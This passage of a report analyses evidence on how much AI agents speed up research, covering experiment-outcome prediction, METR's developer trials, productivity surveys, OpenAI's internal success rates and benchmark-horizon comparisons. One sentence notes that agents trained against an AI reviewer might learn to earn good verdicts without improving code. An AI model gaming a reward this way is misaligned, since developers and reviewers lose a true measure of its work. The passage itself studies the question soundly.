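There are also too few of these tasks to fit a trend. Faisal reports that METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that tasks involving judgment are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Solved problems can be counted, but there is no obvious way to tell whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" was larger or smaller than a doubling of the time horizon.

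### Guessing how an experiment will turn out

Predicting which ideas will work is a part of research judgment that can be checked. A researcher with twenty ideas and enough chips to test three has to guess which are best, and running all twenty would show how good her guesses were. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested models this way in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*

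The researchers began with a mediocre working solution to each of eight old Kaggle competitions. Three models each proposed four changes to every solution, and then two further changes to each modified solution. The models also wrote the code and ran the experiments. In one experiment, a model added a second classifier and averaged its predictions with the first's, which reduced the loss from 0.432 to 0.361. Half the prompts asked for improvements and half asked for changes that would worsen the score, so that some changes would help and others would hurt. This produced 288 ideas, of which 269 were usable.

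Five models then saw the current code and its score, the idea and the exact change to the code, and had to predict the new score. The table's last column is calculated from the study's other figures:

| Model | Share of variation explained (*R*²) | Right direction | Average prediction when the real change was 1 | Average real change when the prediction was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
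| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

An *R*² of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7. If predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, the model's top-ranked idea achieves on average 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea. So if the best of ten ideas would beat the average idea by 1.5 points, Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would beat it by about 1.05. A laboratory with too few chips would save a lot of computation with such a model, though it would still have to run the experiments to know what worked.

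Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because a real change of 1 went with an average prediction of 0.61 or less. But a good forecaster who is uncertain will also underestimate large changes. If she can't tell which of ten ideas will be a big success, she should predict close to the average for all of them, which will be too low for the one that succeeds.

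To see whether the models are too cautious, we should look at the average real change for a predicted change of 1, which is *R*² divided by the slope in the fourth column. This is 0.49 / 0.61, or 0.80, for Opus 5.5 and lower for the others. By this measure, the models overestimated the effects of their ideas and were not cautious enough.

Accuracy also varied greatly between competitions. Opus 5.5 had an *R*² of 0.94 in the competition on identifying abusive comments but 0.39 in the one on recognising dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's *R*² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Letting the three strongest models reason for longer improved their accuracy, and raised Opus 5.5's overall *R*² from 0.35 to 0.49.

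Real research would probably be harder to predict. Researchers don't propose ideas that are meant to fail, so the ideas a laboratory chooses between when allocating chips differ less in quality than those in the study. This range restriction lowers correlations, as it does among people an employer has already selected. If real outcomes were spread half as widely and the predictions were equally noisy, the correlation would fall from 0.7 to about 0.44. Choosing the idea the model ranked highest would then capture less than half of the possible gain.

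The study has no human predictions to compare with these. Experienced researchers also back many ideas that fail, so an *R*² of 0.49 could be better or worse than they would achieve. People working on a project remember what has already failed. Bansal and colleagues mention other research in which records of past experiments improved models' predictions.

### A limit or a delay

The missing skills may limit how much research AI can automate, however high scores on checkable tasks go. Or models may be acquiring these skills along the same trend as the skills that checkable tasks measure, but with a delay.

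Faster agents create more review work for people. Suppose agents produce 20 changes a day that pass the tests, but only ten are acceptable. The tests can't show which ten, so somebody has to read all 20. If the agents become ten times as fast, there will be 200 changes to read a day. A laboratory could then be limited by how fast its staff can review work, even if the agents never fail a test.

Judgment may also be harder to train, because reinforcement learning needs some way to tell good work from bad. Even people often have no good way to check automated research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out parts of the research process. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between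 benchmark horizons and success on the laboratories' own tasks is growing, which a constant delay would not easily explain.

On the other reading, even a large gap can mean only a short delay. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about six times as long under automatic tests as under maintainers' review. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon under maintainers' review would reach the present level of the other in less than ten months. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so the delay at the same rate would be about 19 to 24 months. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other kinds of work, though at very different levels.

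This arithmetic only works if both horizons grow at the same rate. If the one based on maintainers' judgments doubled every 7.2 months instead, the sixfold gap would become about twentyfold after a year. METR compared the two trends in its 2026 study, but the results were inconclusive. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the true difference could easily be zero. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

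Laboratories' overall progress does not show which of the two readings is right either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic. But Anthropic still has researchers who choose directions and judge results. Its progress therefore shows what agents and people can do together, and a limit on what agents can do alone would become visible only once people could no longer keep up.

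For acceptable code, a delay seems the more likely explanation. Agents can often fix missing documentation and poor formatting once somebody points them out, and METR observed agents making decent but incomplete progress on these faults in 2025. Developers could train a language model to judge code as a maintainer would and use its verdicts as a reward when training agents. METR considers this one way the gap could close, though it would fail if agents learned to get good verdicts without improving the code.

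The evidence on choosing research directions is much weaker. It consists mainly of a change in METR's ratings over one year and a single set of predictions about small experiments. Bansal and colleagues have published their ideas and outcomes, so anyone can test later models on them to see whether *R*² rises as fast as time horizons do. But developers may train on the published outcomes, so a better test would use new experiments each time and have the models and a few experienced researchers predict the results before anyone runs the experiments.

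## Controlled trials of how much time AI saves

To measure how much time AI saves, we have to time people on real work with and without it. Maintainers' reviews show only how much of an agent's code a project would accept, and a developer might repair a flawed change in ten minutes or spend an afternoon finding out that she has to throw it away.

In a randomised trial, people list their tasks first, and a coin flip then decides for each task whether they may use AI. Hard and easy tasks end up in both groups in similar proportions, so a difference in time that is too large to be chance must come from the permission to use AI. If a laboratory instead compared the tasks on which its staff chose to use AI with the tasks on which they didn't, AI could seem to save a lot of time even if it saved none, because staff might have used it mostly for small, routine jobs.

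Controlled trials show better than benchmarks whether an agent's ability carries over to real projects. Participants work on their own code, which must follow unwritten rules and satisfy demanding reviewers. The trials also count the time participants spend instructing the agent, waiting for it and fixing its mistakes, none of which affects a benchmark score.

That extra time can cancel out the benefit of a fairly capable agent. Suppose a task takes a developer 120 minutes by hand. If she tries the agent first, she spends 30 minutes writing instructions and checking its work. If it succeeds, she needs another 40 minutes to tidy up, and if it fails, she starts again by hand. With an agent that succeeds a third of the time, the task takes 30 + (1/3 × 40) + (2/3 × 120) = 123 minutes on average, slightly longer than without AI. If the success rate doubles to two-thirds, the average falls to 97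 minutes, 19% less than without AI.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Early trials used artificial tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write an HTTP server, a program that sends out web pages, as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, took 56% less time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles many programs in the model's training data. Other studies measured real work by counting lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done.

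For its own trial of the AI tools of February to June 2025, METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. One issue was that a function for splitting text into sentences treated the second and third exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. A simulated coin flip then determined whether developers could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers then submitted their changes for the project's normal review and reported how long they had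 spent, including time on any corrections the reviewer asked for.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, at an average of about two hours each. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

change in time = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), which means they worked at about 84% of their normal speed. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this.

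The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts who received a description of the study predicted savings of 39% and 38%. The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. METR (2025) considers the evidence that they misjudged AI's effect stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, because the confidence interval almost reaches zero but is far from what anyone had predicted.

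### Why AI might have slowed them down

Even when AI was allowed, the developers could choose to work without it, so a slowdown means that they often used it when it made them slower, either by mistake or because they preferred working that way.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations with the help of interviews, surveys and 143 hours of labelled screen recordings. They found evidence for five:

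- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably kept using it when it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on issues they were more familiar with.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in such surroundings.
- The AI tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up AI code.
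- The tools did not use knowledge that nobody had written down, such as what a reviewer will insist on.

The evidence on ten other explanations was mixed or unclear. For example, some developers found it less tiring to work with AI and may have accepted a delay in return. In the recordings, waiting for AI output took only 4% of their time, so slow responses alone can't explain much. Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six, which included outdated models and cheating. Only three of 54 recordings showed someone using AI when it was forbidden. All these comparisons split an already small sample, so the findings about causes are tentative.

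The most serious objection to applying the result to a laboratory is that the developers were experts working on mature code. That also describes an engineer who has maintained a company's training software for years, but not a researcher writing a new script for one experiment. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also asked developers to split up any issue that would take more than two hours, so the trial could not detect savings that only appear on longer jobs.

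The models also soon improved a lot. One participant, who worked on the LessWrong website's code, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he could believe AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of the newer models.

The trial is consistent with the benchmark results, but it shows how wrong a casual reading of them could be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour already implied that it would fail most two-hour tasks. METR separately reviewed its code and found no change that a project could merge without further work. An agent with that record could easily take up as much of experienced developers' time as it saved, as in the 120-minute example. Yet even machine learning experts expected it to save the developers more than a third of their time.

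### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It paid $50 an hour, and 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial. The estimates, which METR published in February 2026, point towards a saving:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
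| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR was more worried about the developers and tasks missing from the data. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and the lower pay probably made this worse. Many who did take part held back tasks that they wanted to do with AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others were less likely to finish a task they had submitted if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

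The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would halve the time for 40 of them and save 5% of the time on the other 60, so it would save 23% overall. If she keeps the 40 out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* starts from an overall speedup of 6% and finds speedups from 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers. Deliberately choosing values at the high end gives an estimate of 20%. But a reanalysis can only use tasks that developers submitted, and AI may have saved even more time on the ones they held back.

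Developers' time had also become harder to measure. If a developer starts an agent on one task and works on another while she waits, she has to decide how to divide that time between the two. If she reports all of it for both, AI will seem to save less time than it does. Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so a difference in time may partly reflect a difference in the finished work.

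In its progress report for that winter, METR concluded that recent models speed developers up but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. The conclusion about speed is plausible, since the estimate for the original developers changed from a clear slowdown to a probable speedup. The trial gives very little information about how large the speedup is.

### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 on one script

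METR could have avoided some of these problems by paying more for shorter and more intensive experiments, or by giving everybody the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot that used a single task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model fine-tuning script as much as possible. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

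In this design, participants never have to work without AI and can't hold back tasks. Counting only active time also makes it easier to account for people doing something else while an agent works.

However, the task is itself contrived. It closely resembles Optimize LLM Foundry in RE-Bench, with a clear goal and a single number to improve. METR gave up realism for control, so the pilot does not test whether the gain carries over to real projects. It also used only one task, speeding up a script, which is the kind of work that developers can easily train models to do. Fable 5 might offer a much smaller advantage on a task that requires choosing what to measure.

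Both groups had AI, so the figure of 1.8 is the labour uplift from Fable 5 relative to Opus 4.6. Even on this task, the total uplift relative to working without AI depends on how much Opus 4.6 helps. The total is 1.8 if Opus 4.6 gives no advantage, and about 2.7 if it makes people 1.5 times as fast.

A large saving in time can also accompany a small difference in final results. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group reduced the script's running time from 300 seconds to 100 in eight hours, while the Fable 5 group reached 100 seconds after 4.4 hours and 90 seconds after eight. The Fable 5 group would have reached 100 seconds 1.8 times as fast, but its final script would take only 10% less time to run. The time saved is the better measure if the laboratory would have stopped at 100 seconds and moved on, but the final result matters more if the script will run thousands of times.

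Opus 4.6 had already passed 97% of its runs on RE-Bench, so a better model could barely improve on that pass rate. In the pilot, METR timed people working with each model and still found a large difference.

### What people believe about their own productivity

Surveying people is much easier than timing them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. One of these asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them.

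METR had expected gains in speed to exceed gains in value. If a researcher spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, her speed multiplier is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9, even if the website is worth almost nothing to her project.

Both answers may be too high. The developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents in 2026 overestimated value by the same factor, the true medians would be between about 0.9 and 1.3. This is a rough illustration, because the survey covered different people and newer tools, and nobody has measured how inaccurate such beliefs were in 2026.

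METR found other reasons to doubt the reported gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so.

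A survey may still detect change over time. Respondents put their value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. If they exaggerated each figure by the same factor, their true multiplier still grew about 1.5-fold between March 2025 and March 2026. But they gave all three figures in one sitting, so the 2025 figure depends on memory and the 2027 figure is a guess. METR wants to survey the same people again.

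The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence because an employee who pays for the tools does not receive all the value the tools create. It suggests that a future survey take away some respondents' access, which would give respondents a reason to answer carefully.

Researchers can also study records of how people use agents. METR's list of short research notes, *Notas de investigación*, includes an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff. The analysis aimed to find an upper limit on the productivity gain from AI. Studying transcripts doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but the transcripts don't show which of the tasks people would have done without it.

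### Choosing a design and a sample size

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether an agent completes set tasks alone | How much time it saves people on their own projects |
| Trial that randomises each of a person's own tasks | Whether AI speeds up the real work that people submit | The effect on tasks they hold back and on people who refuse to take part |
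| Trial that gives each person AI for all tasks or for none | The effect on a person's whole mix of work | The effect on people who refuse to work without AI, or a small effect without a very large sample |
| Trial of two models on one fixed task | Which model makes people faster on that task, and by how much | Whether the advantage carries over to real projects |
| Survey | What people believe, including about work that is hard to time | Whether they are right |
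| Transcripts | What people use agents for, and a rough limit on the time saved | What people would have done without AI |

Even with a perfect estimate of time saved, a laboratory could not predict how much faster its models will improve, because that also depends on its supply of chips.

A trial also has to be large enough. Suppose a laboratory wants to detect a 1.2-fold speedup, which means that tasks take 17% less time. It flips a coin for each task and wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. The number of tasks it needs in each group is approximately

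*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / (ln 1.2)²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of completion time, after allowing for how long the developer expected the task to take. The confidence interval from the 2025 trial implies a *σ* of about 0.62, if we treat the tasks as independent. That gives about 180 tasks in each group, or 360 in all, compared with 246 in the trial. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, the developers' pay would be about $108,000.

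This calculation assumes that AI helps every developer equally. If the average speedup is 1.2 but about two-thirds of developers have speedups between 1.0 and 1.5, the laboratory also needs enough developers to average out their differences. It would need around 440 tasks in total with 50 developers, or around 870 with only 16.

A trial with one fixed task gets only one result from each person. If people's times on it vary as much as the task times did in 2025, detecting a 1.2-fold speedup would take about 360 participants. At roughly $1,800 for an eight-hour attempt, about what METR paid its RE-Bench experts, the trial would cost around $650,000. About 35 participants would be enough to detect a 1.8-fold speedup, so a fixed task is far more practical for comparing models that differ a lot.

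A larger sample cannot correct for tasks that developers withhold from a trial. In METR's late-2025 trial, the margin of error for the new developers was already about as small as a laboratory would need to detect a 1.2-fold speedup. Another thousand tasks would have made it smaller, but developers would still have held back the work they most wanted to do with AI.

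## Laboratory records compared with benchmark results

A laboratory's own records cover the kind of work that developers held back from METR's trial, because staff who are allowed to use AI for anything leave a log each time they use it. These records show how often agents finish the tasks researchers actually give them, but not how long the same work would have taken without AI, because there is no comparison group.

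OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, in two 2026 reports that share the main title *Research acceleration*. The first, from September 6, covers the year up to August, and the second, from November 18, continues to October.

### How OpenAI graded delegated tasks

Researchers gave these tasks to coding agents in the course of their work, not as tests. An AI system that OpenAI calls an "agentic classifier" judged the results. For each task, OpenAI needed an estimate of how long a person would have taken and evidence of whether the agent had succeeded.

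Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why an evaluation crashes on long documents. The task's estimated length might be three hours, which puts it in the two-to-four-hour band. It counts as a success if there is evidence that the agent fixed the crash. If the outcome is uncertain, OpenAI leaves the task out.

Leaving out uncertain cases could greatly affect the reported success rate. If agents succeeded in 40 sessions, failed in 30, and had uncertain outcomes in another 30, the reported rate would be 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

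METR pays people to attempt many of its tasks, but OpenAI only estimated how long people would need. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues used an automated method to study how people use OpenAI's Codex agent, and estimated how long requests would take "an experienced human". If such estimates are consistently half the true time, the tasks OpenAI counts as three hours long would take people six, and its agents can do longer tasks than the estimates suggest.

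The two reports also treat human help differently. In September, OpenAI counted a task as a success even if a researcher had stepped in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The main figures in November count only tasks that agents finished without intervention. This rule is closer to a benchmark's but stricter than a laboratory needs. An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed, because the researcher may have changed her mind about what she wanted.

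### Half of the three-hour tasks

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November results:

| Estimated human time | Finished without intervention in March | In October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success varied widely by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, they succeeded without help on 79% of tasks when monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% when writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Companies have usually already optimised that code heavily. METR (2026) warned in July that agents may find good solutions to "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve highly optimised algorithms at the frontier. The low success rate on inference and serving code fits that warning.

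Because success rates differ this much between types of task, the overall rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving code, and agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks, overall success rises from 30% to 47%. OpenAI's September report found a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs between January and August, and it cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise in success.

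Changes in what people delegate may also have hidden some improvement. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's researchers also began delegating more ambitious tasks, the three-hour tasks in October may have been harder than those in March.

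One piece of evidence in the September report does not depend on a classifier. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel to which the questions had moved. One team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because attendance had fallen. Agents were apparently giving researchers technical help that other employees used to provide.

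Agents had taken over much less of the choice of what to work on. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of their output in the September data. In November, interviewed staff still criticised agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), though they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A success rate on delegated tasks does not measure the work that researchers keep for themselves, so even a rate of 100% would not mean that the laboratory had automated its research.

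OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, agents multiply the value of each person's work by about 1.7. If labour and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumed, giving up 30% of the compute implies a factor of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4. Both estimates are far below the fourfold to ninefold labour uplift that Cotra calculated for a doubling of progress, though they rely on 101 people's answers to a hypothetical question.

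### Naam's factor of 33

In September, OpenAI wrote that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam, a technology writer, used the November figures to argue that benchmarks make agents look far more capable than they are in real research. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, he estimates that the horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon. He gets a factor of 41 for Google, using data on internal work from the Gemini 4 Argon model card.

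To get these ratios, Naam needed a benchmark horizon for the models the laboratories were using. He estimated it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the relation between index scores and METR's horizons. GPT-5, for example, scores 150 on the index and has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon is perhaps 25 minutes. If the horizon doubles every five points, a model that scores 170 has an 80% horizon of 25 × 2<sup>4</sup> minutes, or almost seven hours. An error of five points in the model's score would double or halve the estimated horizon.

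He then compared that with the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside the company. We can roughly reproduce this for OpenAI by fitting METR's logistic curve to the two October success rates. If we place the bands at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the curve gives a 50% success rate at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. But 16 minutes is about a tenth as long as the tasks in the lower band, so this estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

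Naam also gives much larger ratios. He estimates that the frontier's 80% horizon on September 1 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times his estimate of Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If he used the same internal horizons for the factors of 33 and 41, the matched benchmark horizons are both a little over six hours.

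The factor of 33 is a fairer comparison than the factor of 133 because it uses the same models on both sides. The matched horizon of about 6.6 hours is also plausible. METR has measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, and 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter, which gives about five to seven hours. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, by contrast, would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours.

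The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. A matched 80% horizon of 6.6 hours would usually correspond to a 50% horizon of 26 to 40 hours, which is 12 to 18 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's records. OpenAI's success rates fall more gradually with task length than METR's, perhaps because researchers delegate such varied work. Agents would then fail some very short tasks and complete some very long ones, which would flatten the curve and put the 80% point at a very short task length.

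### Tasks that nobody could finish

Naam answers the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a result that came from a bug, or to use a dataset that a colleague has deleted. Benchmark designers normally make sure each task has a solution. If 30% of delegated tasks had none, even a perfect agent would succeed only 70% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be zero.

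To see how much this matters, we can assume that some share of the tasks in both bands was impossible, divide OpenAI's success rates by the remaining share, and fit the curve again:

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Growth | Benchmark horizon (6.6 hours) divided by October's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 24 |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 1.9-fold | 12 |
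| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 3.1-fold | 5 |

Nobody has published the true share of impossible tasks. Agents completed 79% of the monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those can have been impossible, but the share could be higher for open-ended requests. Even a modest number of impossible tasks would greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon, so Naam's factor of 33 may exaggerate the difference between benchmarks and real work.

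Other errors could make the true gap larger. METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed automatic tests, even after allowing for how strictly they judge human code. If OpenAI's classifier also accepts work that a careful reviewer would send back, agents succeed less often than OpenAI reports. Researchers may also avoid delegating tasks they expect an agent to fail, in which case the agents' success rate across all of the researchers' work would be lower still.

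### Contractors and maintainers

The two horizons may also measure human time differently. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks by how long they take skilled people without task-specific context. When they compared outside contractors with a project's maintainers on the same issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

Suppose a training script reads some of its data twice. A maintainer who remembers a similar bug fixes it in 20 minutes, while a contractor takes two hours, mostly to learn how the script works. An agent fixes half of the bugs like this one. Its 50% horizon is two hours if we measure the task by the contractor's time and 20 minutes if we measure it by the maintainer's.

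If METR's ratings reflect how long contractors take and OpenAI's reflect how long its own staff take, we should divide Naam's factor of 33 by between 5 and 18, which leaves a gap of between 1.8 and 6.6. The same adjustment would reduce Google's factor of 41 to between 2.3 and 8.2. If 30% of the tasks are also impossible, OpenAI's gap could disappear.

This correction may be too large. OpenAI describes its ratings only as the estimated time a human would take, so the classifier may have estimated the time for someone less familiar with the code. The range of 5 to 18 also comes from a small comparison on one organisation's code.

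Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured, but part is a real difference between the test and the work. METR's tasks require very little knowledge of a particular project, whereas an agent at OpenAI may fail because nobody told it why the team abandoned a method in the spring. Changing how we count human time wouldn't make agents better at work that requires such knowledge.

Naam's ratio is therefore a poor estimate of how much benchmarks exaggerate, but his more general warning is well supported. A manager who took an 80% horizon of six hours literally would expect agents to finish most six-hour assignments alone, but at OpenAI, agents finished 35% of assignments of about that length.

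### Falling behind or just behind

If the benchmark horizon stays 33 times the internal one and both double every 3.6 months, as METR's horizons do, real work is about five doublings, or 18 months, behind. But Naam argues that the growth rates differ. He found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend, so the gap would widen and the delay would not stay constant.

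OpenAI's figures for March and October support him if we look only at the 80% horizon, which grew 1.3-fold in seven months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have meant growth of about 3.8-fold. But the 50% horizon from the same fit grew 2.6-fold, from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours. It doubled every five months, which is still slower than METR's trend but much closer to it.

If no agent could have completed 30% of the tasks in either month, the 50% horizon on the remaining tasks grew 3.8-fold, the same as METR's trend. The impossible tasks might then explain the entire apparent slowdown. This calculation uses four success rates, and changes in delegation could have affected all of them, so the evidence for slower growth in real work is weak.

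The difference in speed between contractors and maintainers might also affect how fast horizons grow. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers whether to discount the horizons for this difference. If contractors always take six times as long as maintainers, the discount shortens every horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. If contractors instead needed a fixed eight minutes to get oriented, tasks that take them 10 and 20 minutes would take maintainers 2 and 12 minutes, so an agent whose horizon doubled in contractors' time would improve sixfold in maintainers' time. The eight minutes would hardly matter for tasks of many hours.

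The 80% horizon can also barely change while agents become much more useful. Suppose a researcher needs three hours to do a task by hand, or 20 minutes to instruct an agent and check its work. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. With March's success rate of 23%, the average time is 20 + (0.77 × 180), or about 159 minutes, a saving of 12%. With October's rate of 46%, it is 117 minutes, a saving of 35%. The saving nearly triples, although the agent's success rate on three-hour tasks is still far below 80%.

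Reliability matters more when checking is slow or mistakes are expensive. An agent that damages one in five long training runs without anyone noticing could cost more than it saves.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Naam's comparison uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has not published success rates as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic has instead published the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. The Rundown AI explains that Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

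The 26% is a share of work, so we can't compare it with a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. By Amdahl's law, if that 26% took people no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). A larger labour uplift would have to come from help with the tasks that people still led, or from people changing what they work on.

METR has seen much more of Anthropic's data than the public has. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could examine, which included training compute by area,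 benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 relative to before |
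|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. Suppose a company's models improve by 14 points a year for two years, from 130 to 144 to 158. If the company records the middle score as 140, its models will seem to have gained 10 points in the first year and 18 in the second, a 1.8-fold acceleration, even though the true rate was constant. The other is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Its scores would then be a better guide than theirs to how fast models are really improving.

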